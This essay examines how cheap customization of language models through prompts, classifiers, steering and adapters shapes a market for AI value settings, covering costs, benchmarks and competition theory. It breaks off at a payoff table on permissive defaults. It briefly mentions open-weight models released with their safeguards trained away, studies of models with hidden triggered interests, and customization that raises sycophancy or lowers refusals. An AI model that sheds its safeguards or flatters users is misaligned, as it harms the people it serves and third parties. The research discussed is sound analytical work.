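# How falling costs of alignment customization change the market for values

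## What value customization is and what it costs

Value customization is the practice of changing which requests an AI model accepts, which values it favours or how it speaks, without building a new model. Most of these models are large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and power chatbots, tutoring services, writing tools and help desks. Developers used to decide during training how a model would handle contested requests, and the decision applied to every user. Changing it meant gathering new examples and training again. A company can now change much of this behaviour with a page of written policy, a menu of settings or a training run that costs tens of dollars.

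Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot for a scene in which a soldier dies of a stomach wound, in full anatomical detail. In a teen mode, the chatbot writes the death without describing the wound. With no mode selected, it describes the wound in one sentence and declines to go further. On a platform for adult fiction, whose operator has told the model that graphic violence is acceptable, it supplies the full detail. The same model can give all three answers because each comes from a different value setting, a particular configuration of the model's values and limits. The default is the setting a user gets without choosing one. A permissive setting allows requests that most vendors' defaults don't allow.

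Several firms can stand between the model and the novelist. The developer trains the base model. A modifier changes someone else's model, usually by training it further. The deployer puts a model in front of users in a product, as the fiction platform does. A vendor is any firm that sells access to a model, whether or not it trained the model. One company may fill all these roles, or they may be split among several. If the developer has released an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts and that fix the model's behaviour). With a closed model, outsiders can change only what the developer lets them change.

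In a "market for values", customers buy access to a model together with a value setting or the right to choose one. A school pays for a tutor that avoids certain subjects, and a hospital pays for an assistant that discusses drug doses frankly with its nurses. Other sellers supply the means to get a particular setting, including filters, training services and models they have already modified. The setting often has no separate price, because the vendor bundles it with the subscription and hopes it will attract or keep customers.

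Once settings are cheap to make, three questions arise. Do norms split, so that the standard for what a machine should help with varies between products, or between settings of one product, even for the same request? Does liability shift when a developer, a modifier and a deployer have each shaped an answer that does harm, perhaps to people outside the transaction (an externality)? And do vendors loosen their settings because they lose customers by refusing requests and lose little by agreeing? The answers depend partly on who can customize what, and at what price.

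### The layers of customization

Companies and researchers customize models in five main ways, which differ in what setup requires and in how much they change the model itself.

| Layer | What it changes | Who can use it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions and settings menus | The text that the model receives along with the request | Deployers; users, where the vendor offers a menu | Extra text to process with every request |
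| Policy-reading classifier | Which inputs and outputs get through | Any deployer able to run the filter, whoever made the main model | A second model's work on each item |
| Steering | The model's internal activity, or its choice of the next token | Whoever runs the model itself | Preparation once, then some extra computation per token |
| Adapter | A small set of added parameters | The developer; any modifier of an open-weight model | One training run per value setting |
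| Adapter generated on demand | The same, for any combination of policies | The same | One larger training run for all combinations |

Instructions, filters, steering and the swapping of ready-made adapters all count as runtime customization, because they take effect while the model is in use.

The simplest method is to give the model written instructions. The deployer writes a system prompt, a passage the model receives before every user's message, with instructions such as "speak simply," "do not discuss betting odds," or "put privacy before convenience." A settings menu can work the same way, but the user chooses from passages the vendor has already written.

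Instruction, the cheapest method, works surprisingly well on models that already follow instructions well. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) tried to make open-weight models express 15 values, including honesty, curiosity and privacy, by instruction, by training and by both. They then gave each model 6,360 writing requests on political topics and counted how often the intended value appeared. The instruction-following version of OLMo 2 expressed it in 2.7 percent of answers with neither method, 3.9 percent after training, 53.8 percent when instructed and 56.4 percent with both. Instructions had no effect on base models, which have not yet learned to follow them, while training alone raised the rate to between 5 and 11 percent. The test probably overstates the effect of instruction somewhat, because telling a model to display honesty is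 the most direct way to produce text in which another model will detect honesty.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, ran a harder test. They took 152 value profiles from a survey of Americans, gave a model dilemmas in which two values conflict, and measured the correlation between the ranking of values in its advice and the ranking in the person's profile, where 1 is a perfect match. The open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.13 with no personalization. An instruction that named the two values most relevant to the person in that dilemma, along with values to play down, raised the score to 0.37. A trained adapter alone scored 0.38, and the adapter combined with that instruction scored 0.52. Longer instructions were not necessarily better, since giving the model the person's whole profile of 19 values scored only 0.29.

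A policy-reading classifier leaves the main model unchanged and checks its inputs or outputs against a written policy that the deployer supplies at the moment of use. Older filters learn from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. They have to infer the policy from the labels, so changing the policy requires new labels and retraining. On 29 October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a policy-reading classifier in two sizes (120 billion and 20 billion parameters) that anyone may download, modify and deploy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model takes a policy and a piece of content, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A gaming forum can write a rule about posts on cheating, or a review site a rule about reviews that look fake, and a rewritten rule applies from the next item on. The deployer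 decides whether a verdict leads to a block, a warning or nothing.

A filter can make a product stricter than the model behind it, but it cannot make the model answer a request it would refuse. Where the vendor's own filter, rather than the model, is blocking responses, rewriting the filter's policy can loosen the product as quickly as tighten it. OpenAI says it uses its internal version of the tool this way, often launching a new model under stricter policies and then adjusting them as it learns about the risks in actual use.

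Filtering by reasoning is slow and takes substantial computing power. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used as much as 16 percent of total compute in some of its recent launches. The company limits this by using small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that needs a closer look. It also acknowledges that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform one that reasons from the policy.

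Steering acts inside the model or at the point where it picks its next token, so only someone who runs the model can do it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested a version in which the operator compares the model's internal activity on texts that express a value with its activity on texts that do not, extracts the main direction of difference, and adds that direction back in while the model writes. The model's parameters stay the same, and the operator can drop the adjustment for the next user. This method reached a correlation of 0.34 on its own and 0.48 when combined with the instruction. The researchers tested only prompt-based methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a closed Google model, because the others need access to the model's internals. The two-value instruction raised that model's score from 0.06 to 0.35.

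Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, steer the choice of tokens instead. For each candidate token, a second model estimates the probability that the complete answer will be safe. This estimate is the "value" in the title, a technical term unrelated to moral values. The method removes every candidate whose estimate is below a threshold *c* and picks among the rest, keeping their relative probabilities unchanged.

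Any such filter will sometimes interfere with a safe answer, but the researchers prove a limit on how often. If a share *p* of the model's unfiltered answers are safe, a filter with threshold *c* disturbs at most *c*/(1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*)/*p* of them (if *p* differs between prompts, the second factor is an average). For a model that is safe 95 percent of the time, a threshold of 0.2 disturbs at most 1.3 percent of the safe answers, 0.5 at most 5.3 percent, and 0.8 at most 21 percent. A vendor that let its customers choose *c* would let them decide how much interference to accept in exchange for more caution. The proof assumes that the true probability is known. An operator using a learned estimate has to calibrate the threshold on a separate set of safe answers.

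An adapter is a small set of parameters added to a model and trained while the original model stays frozen. The usual kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, alters a large table of numbers by adding the product of two thin ones. A square table with 4,096 rows and columns holds 16.8 million numbers. The two thin tables of a rank-4 adapter, the size that Arora and colleagues used, hold 32,768 in total, about 0.2 percent as many. This small size makes an adapter cheap to train and lets a deployer store dozens and swap them between customers. People who modify open-weight models can train adapters without anyone's permission, and some use that freedom to release models with the safeguards removed.

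However, a service whose users differ in age, country and preference may need a separate adapter for each combination of its policies, and *n* policies allow 2ⁿ combinations, or 256 for eight policies. *Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, July 2026) replaces these adapters with a single network that generates one for whichever combination is needed. The network turns each policy into a list of numbers, leaves out the policies the operator has switched off, and outputs adapter parameters for the rest. It learns from answers the target model wrote, some with a given policy in the prompt and some without, so that it associates each policy with the reasoning that policy produces.

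In Pathmanathan and Huang's test, a 7-billion-parameter model gave safe answers 97.6 percent of the time with a generated adapter and every policy switched on, 93.6 percent with the policies written into the prompt instead, and 80.0 percent with neither. The adapter method used 577 tokens on average, compared with 2,082 for the prompt method, because the policy text didn't have to be included in every request. A prompt costs almost nothing to write, but it can be more expensive than an adapter for a service with enough traffic.

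Switching individual policies on and off worked less precisely. When the researchers switched off the policies on privacy and sexual content, how often the 7-billion-parameter model reasoned about misinformation also changed by 34 percent, although the misinformation policy was still on. In areas such as violence, where the developer's original training had already taught the base model to refuse, switching a policy off changed the safety of its answers only a little. The tests covered only models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so how the method would behave on the much larger models that vendors sell is an open question.

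### What it costs to train a value

The claim that a value costs tens of dollars comes from a simple calculation. Arora and colleagues report that training 15 models, one for each value, took about three days on eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip for data centres. That is 3 × 24 × 8 = 576 chip-hours, or about 38 per value. At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, each value costs about $77 and all 15 cost $1,152. The $2 is an assumption, not a quoted price, but even at $4 an hour a value would cost only about $154.

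The cost per value varied widely around the average, because the training sets ranged from 637 pairs of answers to 66,509. If training time rises in proportion to the number of pairs, the largest set (empathy) cost about $360, the middle one (legality) about $46, and the smallest less than $4. A firm will also probably need more than one run to get what it wants. Arora and colleagues tried four settings of a parameter that controls how far training can move the model from its starting point. If the three days cover only one setting, trying all four brings the average to roughly $300 per value.

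Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) needed fewer resources in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*. They wrote 594 statements expressing ten human values and had a model rate each one from 1 to 6. They then trained the model to give the lowest rating to statements of one chosen value while keeping its other ratings unchanged. Each run took about three hours on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, but their stated total of around 60 hours for ten values implies six hours each. They also trained each value in the upward direction, which would explain the doubling, though they don't say so. At the same assumed rent, a value costs between $6 and $12.

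Poole and Jahanbakhsh report that a whole project took roughly $900 and 24 chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the chips account for about $48 of that, so training was a small part of the total. Most of the rest presumably went to the commercial models that wrote the dilemmas and graded some 20,000 answers for each personalization method.

The older way to change a model's values is to collect new human preference data. People read two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and training pushes the model toward the kind of answer they chose. None of these three teams paid for new comparisons to train on. The average training set in the study by Arora and colleagues held about 14,100 pairs. If an annotator took a minute per pair and cost $20 an hour, a new set that size would take 236 hours and cost about $4,700, roughly sixty times the cost of the computing. Collecting three opinions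 per pair, as Arora and colleagues did when they checked their labels by hand, would raise the cost to $14,000.

Both the minute and the wage are guesses, and probably low. Annotators have to read two answers, which may be long, and make a hard judgment. Even in the hand check, where they only had to identify the values reflected in a single answer, annotators disagreed in 46 percent of examples about whether any of the listed values was present.

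The fall in cost has mainly been in the price of the data. Arora and colleagues took four public datasets, most of them with human labels that somebody else had already paid for, and had a language model sort the pairs by the values they express. Reusing existing data this way saves money, but it saves less for a deployer with unusual requirements, such as a religious school or a poison-control line, whose values the public datasets hardly cover. Such a deployer has to rely on written instructions, statements like those Nie and colleagues wrote, or examples from another model.

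The cost also recurs because, as Einbinder and colleagues point out, a firm that customizes by training has to repeat the work whenever its objective or the base model changes. Repetition hardly matters for the training itself, at $77 a run, but it matters a good deal for the checking that ought to follow each run.

### The costs that have not fallen

A modifier can train an adapter in an afternoon, but finding out what the adapter did takes longer because the changed parameters are just numbers. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, tried to solve this by training a further adapter that makes a modified model describe its own modifications. On models with a hidden interest in one topic that surfaced only under a particular condition, the method scored 4.76 out of 5 for naming the topic, compared with 1.38 for asking the same models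 twenty ordinary questions. But the researchers needed 4,660 practice models, and an adapter trained for one kind of change was essentially useless for another. A deployer that buys a modified model therefore still has to test it mostly by asking it questions, which is a poor way to find behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

Testing matters more because changing one value setting also changes other behavior. Arora and colleagues found that training and instructing a model for any of their 15 values, even legality, which has little to do with friendliness, made it express more empathy and validate the user more. They connect this with sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. They also gave each model 500 harmful requests. Models customized for honesty, empathy or legality refused more of them than before, while models customized for creativity refused fewer.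 The drop for creativity was larger than for values the researchers had deliberately included as bad ones, such as deception. A deployer that orders a more imaginative writing assistant may therefore also get a less cautious one. Some loosening of settings could happen this way without any vendor deciding on it.

The evidence on general ability is more reassuring, though mixed. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic barely moved in the same study. Earlier work by Ibrahim and colleagues had found that training models to be warm made them less accurate. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to their training data, which came from datasets that people had built to improve question answering. Poole and Jahanbakhsh saw reasoning quality fall as personalization grew stronger. An automated judge gave the unmodified model 4.0 out of 5 and the model with both adapter and instruction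 3.4. Human readers gave a sample of the same answers 4.1 and 3.9. Much of the apparent loss may therefore come from the automated judge, which seems to give lower scores to advice that puts status or achievement ahead of care for others.

A setting may also fail to produce the behavior it is named for. The models that Nie and colleagues trained on a survey lowered their ratings of the chosen value by an average of 2.3 to 2.6 points on a six-point scale, for statements they had not seen before. The researchers then asked the models to judge everyday quarrels from an online forum. On a measure of how far the judgments moved in the intended direction, the three models averaged shifts of 5, 11 and 19 percent. For conformity, none of the models' judgments moved in that direction, although their survey ratings had dropped. The wording appears to be the cause. Most of the conformity statements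 were about following and obeying, and when the researchers rewrote them to describe things a person actively does, the shift became positive in all three models. A buyer who sees only the label "low conformity" could not tell which version they had bought.

Legal review has not become cheaper along with chips either. Each new value setting is in effect a promise to parents, patients, a regulator or someone else, and a lawyer must check it against the rules on consumers, children and professional advice wherever the vendor sells the product. A modifier working in the European Union must also know whether its training run crosses the compute threshold above which it takes on a developer's duties. At an assumed $300 an hour, about fifteen minutes of a lawyer's time costs as much as the average training run. Legal costs grow with the number of settings on offer, so a vendor that can train fifty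 for a few thousand dollars may still have reason to offer only five.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models follow the policies people write for them. It pairs each of 1,000 conversations, on subjects such as privacy, fraud and sexual content, with three policies of rising difficulty. The easiest has about 16 independent rules. The next adds exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules in all. The hardest restates everything in invented terminology, so that a model cannot rely on prior knowledge about safety. The model must name exactly the rules that the conversation breaks, typically five to seven. Its score is the percentage of cases in which it names the complete set and nothing extra.

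| Model | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terminology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

The measure is harsh. A model that judged each of 16 rules correctly 96 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole set right only about half the time. A deployer deciding only whether to block a message may need just one rule to be flagged correctly. The column for invented terminology is a stress test, since companies mostly write policies in words that models know.

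The result in the middle column is harder to dismiss. Real policies are full of exceptions (no graphic injuries, except in history lessons; no medical doses, except for verified staff), and on policies like these the free filter got the full set right one time in fifty. Zhang and colleagues traced typical errors to surface matching. Models treated a statement the chatbot had quoted or denied as one it had endorsed, or applied an exception because a single phrase resembled its condition.

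More computation restores some of the reliability. When gpt-oss-safeguard-120b judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy laid out for it, its score on exceptions and conditions rose from 2.0 to 42.3 percent. That takes nearly thirty checks per conversation instead of one. GPT-5.5 also did better when it could reason for longer, and the gain was largest on the hardest policies. A deployer with many users and thin margins may choose a shorter policy to avoid the extra expense.

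## The case that cheap customization serves people with different values

People want different things from the same model. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who types "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer to hear that healing takes time. A vendor with only one default has to favor one group over the other.

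The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to see how common such disagreement is. Participants saw everyday requests and picked the answer they liked best from four, some of which leaned toward one end of a value scale. The main scales ran from secular to traditional values and from self-expression to economic and physical security. All four combinations had substantial support in every country. The researchers also gave the same requests to 21 models. The models' English answers were almost all secular and self-expressive, and matched only 41 percent of people's preferences.

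Supporters of cheap customization expect competition to fill this gap. When a new value setting required a large training effort, a vendor could save money by leaving a minority unhappy. Now that it takes only a $77 run or a paragraph of instructions, the vendor saves much less, and a competitor can serve any group the vendor neglects. Models can already express a wider range of values than their independent answers usually show. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked models to write four answers at once that represented diverse values, 60 percent of the sets included at least one traditional answer, compared with 15 percent when the models wrote the four answers independently.

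### Two biased vendors and one user

Competition might help users even if no vendor shares their goals. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (first released in 2025), Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) consider a doctor who consults AI models built by drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug. The researchers show that the doctor can still get advice as good as a perfectly aligned model would give, if the companies' biases differ in the right way.

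In their model, a user has to act without knowing some relevant fact, such as which disease a patient has. The vendors' models have information about it. The version closest to an ordinary purchase has four steps:

1. Each vendor commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its model will reply at every point in any conversation.
2. The user compares the rules and picks the one vendor whose model will serve her best on average.
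3. She talks to that model, draws her conclusions and acts.
4. Everyone receives a payoff that depends on her action and on the facts. This includes the vendors she turned down.

The last step is unusual because vendors in this model earn nothing from being chosen. They care about what the user does. A drug company, for example, cares whether a doctor prescribes its drug, not whose chatbot recommended it. So the result applies to vendors that want to steer people and doesn't directly describe vendors that want subscriptions.

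The result depends on market alignment, the condition that vendors' differing goals, taken together, cover what the user wants. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the user's payoff from action *a* when the facts are *y*, and *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) the payoff of vendor *i*. Market alignment holds with error ε if there are weights *w*ᵢ, none of them negative, and a constant *c* such that

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* is within ε of *u*(*a*, *y*) for every *a* and *y*.

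With two vendors, the user's goal then lies between theirs. Suppose two drug companies each value the patient's health, plus a bonus *b* if the doctor prescribes their own drug. The average of their goals is health plus *b*/2, whichever drug the doctor picks. Because this bonus is the same for both drugs, the average ranks them exactly as the doctor would.

Collina and colleagues also give a courtroom example that shows why competition matters. A judge gets 2 points for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and is advised by a prosecutor and a defence attorney. The prosecutor gets the same points as the judge if the defendant is convicted and nothing otherwise, while the defence attorney gets the same points as the judge if the defendant is acquitted and nothing otherwise. The two advisers' points therefore always add up to the judge's. Two thirds of defendants are guilty, and both advisers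 know which.

If each adviser ignores the other, the prosecutor says nothing useful, because a judge with no information will convict. The defence attorney calls every innocent defendant innocent, and half of the guilty ones too. The word "innocent" is then right half the time, which is just enough for the judge to acquit, since the example assumes that she acquits when the odds are even. The average points per case are as follows.

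| What the judge relies on | Prosecutor | Defence attorney | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so she always convicts | 1.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| The defence attorney's slanted report | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| The truth | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 |

The slanted report helps the judge no more than having no report. Suppose she will rely on only one adviser, and both advisers know this. If she is about to use the slanted report, the prosecutor can win her over by offering the truth, doubling the prosecutor's score from 0.67 to 1.33. If she is about to convict everyone, the defence attorney can win her over in the same way, raising the defence's score from 0 to 0.67. Once both offer the truth, neither can win her over by offering anything worse for her.

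The general proof follows the same reasoning. Suppose the user is doing worse than she would with a perfectly aligned vendor. Her goal is a weighted sum of the vendors' goals, so a change that helps her must also help at least one vendor. That vendor can adopt the rule a perfectly aligned vendor would use, and she will pick it. In a Nash equilibrium, where no vendor wants to change its rule, she therefore gets at least what a perfectly aligned vendor would give her, minus 2ε. In simulations with up to six vendors, the user always did at least this well, and in most cases adding a second vendor helped her considerably.

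The theorem protects much less against a bias that all vendors share. If the best treatment is physiotherapy, which neither drug company sells, the average of their goals favours a drug by *b*/2. The best constant still leaves an error of *b*/4, so the doctor can lose up to half the bonus. More drug companies would reduce this loss, because each one's bonus would count for less in the average. But if every vendor preferred longer conversations, that bias would not shrink as the market grew.

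Vendors might also satisfy the condition by accident. If they all aim at the user's goal and their errors are independent, the errors tend to cancel out. By Collina and colleagues' formula, about 530 vendors would be enough to keep the error below 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with 95 percent confidence when there are 10 possible actions and 100 possible states of the facts. The formula is conservative, so fewer might be enough, but far fewer than 530 developers make leading models. They also train on similar data, so their errors are probably not independent.

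### Many users

A market with one user can't show why customization matters, because the vendor is already tailoring to that user. In February 2026, Collina, Goel and colleagues extended the model to many users in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*. They compare two kinds of market. In a personalized market, each vendor commits to a separate conversation rule for each user, as a chatbot with accounts and memory can. In an anonymous market, each vendor has a single public rule for everybody. They class open-weight models and anonymous API access as anonymous markets.

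They define two versions of market alignment. Let *V*ⱼ be vendor *j*'s payoff, which can depend on what all the users do, and *u*ᵢ the payoff of user *i*, which depends only on her own action *a*ᵢ and the facts *y*. All the weights λ and *w* are zero or positive, and *c* and *d* are constants. Weak Market Alignment has two parts:

*V*ⱼ ≈ Σᵢ λⱼᵢ*F*ⱼᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *y*) + *c*ⱼ, within an error η

*u*ᵢ ≈ Σⱼ *w*ⱼᵢ*F*ⱼᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *y*) + *d*ᵢ, within an error ε

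*F*ⱼᵢ is what vendor *j* wants from user *i*. The first line requires a vendor's interests to split up user by user, with no interest in combinations of users' actions. The second requires each user's goal to be a weighted sum of what the vendors want from her. This is the one-user condition applied to each user separately.

Strong Market Alignment asks more of the vendors:

*V*ⱼ ≈ Σᵢ λⱼᵢ*u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *y*) + *c*ⱼ, within an error ε

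A vendor of this kind wants only some mixture of what its users want. It may care about some users more than others, but it never wants any of them to do badly. At least one vendor must give each user some weight.

In the personalized market the weak version is enough. In every equilibrium, user *i* gets at least her benchmark minus 2ε minus 2η times the sum of *w*ⱼᵢ/λⱼᵢ over the vendors that count toward her goal. The benchmark is what a perfectly aligned vendor could do for her using only information that all the relevant vendors have, so the guarantee doesn't cover gains from one vendor's exclusive knowledge. The ratio *w*ⱼᵢ/λⱼᵢ grows when the vendors that matter to a user hardly care about her. Unless vendors' interests split up exactly (η = 0), the guarantee is therefore weakest for small groups that no vendor thinks much about, which are the people customization is supposed to help.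 The condition only has to hold for a suitable subset of vendors.

The weak version can fail badly with a single public rule. The researchers prove this with an abstract example, which can be illustrated with two rival shops. Both shops need the same sales forecast, and two AI vendors can supply it. Vendor A has a stake in the first shop and gains 1 if that shop gets the forecast right, but gains 3 if the second shop remains uninformed. Vendor B has the same incentives with the shops swapped. Anything either vendor publishes reaches both shops. Each vendor gets 3 if neither publishes the forecast but only 1 if it is published, so both stay silent and the shops learn nothing.

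With private rules, each vendor gains by informing its own shop, no matter what the other does. Both shops therefore get the forecast, and each vendor ends up with 1 instead of 3. Collina and colleagues compare this to a 1988 result by the economists Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives, in which competition drives prices down to cost when firms can charge each customer a different price.

The same thing can happen when a new user arrives. In another of their examples, a vendor serves one user, whose payoff is 1 if she learns the relevant fact and 0.67 if she has to play safe. The vendor's interests match hers, so it tells her. Then a second user arrives whom the vendor would rather keep uninformed. Under a public rule, the vendor now does best by telling neither of them, and the first user's payoff drops to 0.67 although nothing about her has changed. In the personalized market, she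 keeps her original guarantee no matter who else joins. Similarly, a nurse might lose frank answers about drug doses because teenagers have started using the same chatbot, and a separate setting for hospital staff would restore them.

A settings menu falls between the two kinds of market, because it is a public rule under which users are first asked who they are. Collina and colleagues show that such a rule can serve everyone almost as well as private rules can, if Strong Market Alignment holds and using one round of conversation for the question does little harm. Users have no reason to lie, because each gets her best available treatment by answering truthfully. However, a menu wouldn't solve the shops' problem, since the second shop could choose the first shop's setting. To solve it, the vendor must control who gets which setting.

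### Whether real vendors differ enough

To check whether either condition is realistic, Collina and colleagues used OpinionQA, a dataset of Americans' answers to Pew Research Center opinion surveys and language models' answers to the same questions. Demographic groups stood in for users, and language models stood in for vendors. A group's payoff from an answer was the share of its members who chose it, and a model's payoff was the probability it assigned to that answer. The questions came from a 2017 survey on gender and health and a 2021 survey on the economy and democracy.

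The weak condition held fairly well. Weighted combinations of models matched a group's opinions better than the best single model or a plain average, and the fit improved as the researchers added models, though by less each time. People who described themselves as very conservative were consistently the hardest political group to match. Across the ways of dividing the population, the hardest groups had errors 5 to 20 percent above average.

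The strong condition was harder to satisfy. Its error was 30 to 40 percent larger, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because they measure fit to different things. Poor coverage of some groups is a bigger problem. In the simplest guarantee for a public rule, the possible loss is 2ε divided by the largest weight that any vendor puts on the user. For the worst-covered political group, dividing by that weight multiplied the error by about 7 with the best single model and by more than 10,000 with the worst. Payoffs only run from 0 to 1, so even with a multiplier of 7, an error of 0.07 would make the guarantee nearly worthless. Adding one or two models reduced the multiplier by orders of magnitude. Religious groups needed four or five models, and the fit for Mormon and Jewish respondents relied heavily on particular models.

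These results are weaker evidence about markets than they might seem. The theorems require a bound on the largest error across all answers and questions, but the researchers measured the average error, which can be smaller but never larger. They also defined vendors' payoffs to split exactly by user, so the first half of the weak condition holds by construction. More importantly, a model's survey answers are not its vendor's goals. A vendor whose model sounds moderate on abortion may care mainly about how long people keep chatting.

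If we take models' answers as a guide to vendors' goals, other studies suggest that vendors may be too alike. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. The models clustered at or beyond the edge of the human range, and most were further from the nearest country than the two most different countries were from each other. Any weighted average of these models would fall inside the cluster, so it would not represent a user whose values lie elsewhere. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), a study of 23 models in 13 languages, found that different models' answers had an average similarity of 0.75, compared with 0.66 for answers by different people. That study measured how similar the text was, though, and two answers can read alike while favouring different values.

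However, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reports that leading models differ substantially in the values behind their clinical decisions. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, find that developers keep distinct strengths even as their overall performance converges, but strengths such as coding are capabilities, not values. Vendors may also be able to differ more than their models' defaults suggest, since instructions and adapters can cheaply move a model away from its default. On balance, the OpinionQA test makes market alignment plausible for broad political groups in the United States, but gives much less support for it among small minorities or people in other countries.

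### Whether users choose well and vendors keep their word

The user in these models is extremely competent. She knows how each vendor's AI will behave, picks the best one for her purposes, asks it the right questions and draws the correct conclusions from its replies. In the one-user paper, Collina and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and prove a version of their result for a user who only tends to choose better actions over worse ones. But she must still report her expectations honestly on every turn of the conversation, which may have to be very long. Getting her estimates within 0.1 of the truth, with two possible actions and 95 percent confidence, could take more than 100 trillion rounds by their formulas. That is a worst-case figure, and real conversations might need far fewer rounds, but the relaxed version still offers little practical reassurance.

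Real users may not notice much difference between vendors. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) detected no difference between models from three vendors on any measure, and participants rated the models favourably, but the sample of about 150 people was too small to rule out modest differences. Talking to the models also temporarily shifted participants' values toward more personal concerns. This complicates a theory that treats the user's goal as fixed. If a conversation can change what a user wants, a vendor may be able to satisfy her by changing her goal, and she may rate the result highly.

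People often don't choose the model that serves them. Collina and colleagues suggest that an employer might test several vendors and sign a contract with one. Competition would then favour the employer's goals, which may differ from the staff's. Similarly, a patient gets whichever model the clinic uses, however diverse the market is.

The theorems also require vendors to keep the rules they commit to. Collina and colleagues justify this on the grounds that training a model takes time and money, so a vendor can't quickly change what it has released. But a vendor that can tailor a model with a paragraph of instructions can also rewrite that paragraph after the customer has signed up, and OpenAI already adjusts its filtering policies after launch. Cheap customization therefore makes a vendor's commitment harder to believe, unless a contract or an outside audit holds the vendor to it. Personalization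 also makes auditing harder, because each user sees only the rules that apply to her.

A hospital with a procurement department might protect itself by testing regularly and switching when service gets worse. Someone who uses a chatbot twice a week and has no record of how it used to answer is less likely to manage this.

### People outside the transaction

If all these assumptions hold, each user gets roughly what a perfectly aligned model would give her, but that may be bad for someone else. A landlord, for example, might want letters that will frighten tenants into leaving before their leases end. The theorem applies to the landlord just as it does to the doctor, so competition produces frightening letters. The calculation leaves out the tenants because the model assumes there are no externalities, and each user's payoff depends only on her own action and the facts.

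A supporter of customization could answer that tenants can use AI as well. A good assistant can help a tenant learn what the law allows and that the threats are empty, and cheap customization of AI for advising tenants would increase this benefit. But it only helps people who know that someone is targeting them and have time to respond.

The tenants' best protection may be a bias that all vendors share. If every vendor dislikes seeing tenants frightened, no weighted sum of their goals will match the landlord's, and the guarantee weakens, as it did for the doctor who wanted to prescribe physiotherapy. The same feature of a market that leaves one user poorly served can therefore protect a third party from another user. This protection is fragile, because if one vendor enters whose goal is to give the landlord what he wants, market alignment holds again, with all the weight on that vendor, and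 the theorem again guarantees that the landlord gets his letters. People who expect competition to loosen the rules are concerned with whether such vendors will appear and whether others will follow them.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that "aligned" has no meaning until we say for whom. LaCroix thinks we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. The paper distinguishes "shareholders", who build, deploy, regulate, use or profit from a system, from "stakeholders", whom it affects. The groups overlap, but a system can suit shareholders very well and still be badly misaligned with stakeholders. One of LaCroix's examples is predictive policing software, which directs officers to places with many past arrests and so leads to more arrests there. The residents affected have little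 access to the model or power to correct it.

In these terms, Collina and colleagues' theory is about one kind of shareholder, the user. Customization makes part of LaCroix's problem easier. LaCroix expects alignment to become harder as a system serves more purposes and more kinds of people, and a setting for one hospital's nurses has to satisfy fewer people than a global default. But any setting the nurses choose also affects patients, and a market driven by nurses' choices responds to patients only indirectly.

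The $77 price of the training run also doesn't cover the harms LaCroix describes to underpaid data labelers, to people whose writing developers used without consent, and to the environment from large-scale computing. Most of these harms occur when a developer builds the base model, so a modifier who trains one more adapter adds little to them.

LaCroix concludes that alignment is a matter of governance, meaning institutions that decide which goals a system may pursue, who can inspect it and who can object. Public consultation and independent audits are examples. Collina and colleagues' results are compatible with this. They show that competition can help users considerably when vendors' biases offset one another, and that separate settings can prevent one user's presence from making the service worse for another. But they give no reason to expect that users' tenants, patients or neighbours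 would accept the settings those users prefer.

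## The case that competition pushes settings toward permissiveness

Suppose two AI vendors sell similar models to the same customers, and each must choose a strict or permissive default setting. Each vendor's yearly profit, in invented units, depends on both choices.

| | B is strict | B is permissive |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 13 |
| **A is permissive** | A earns 13, B earns 6 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

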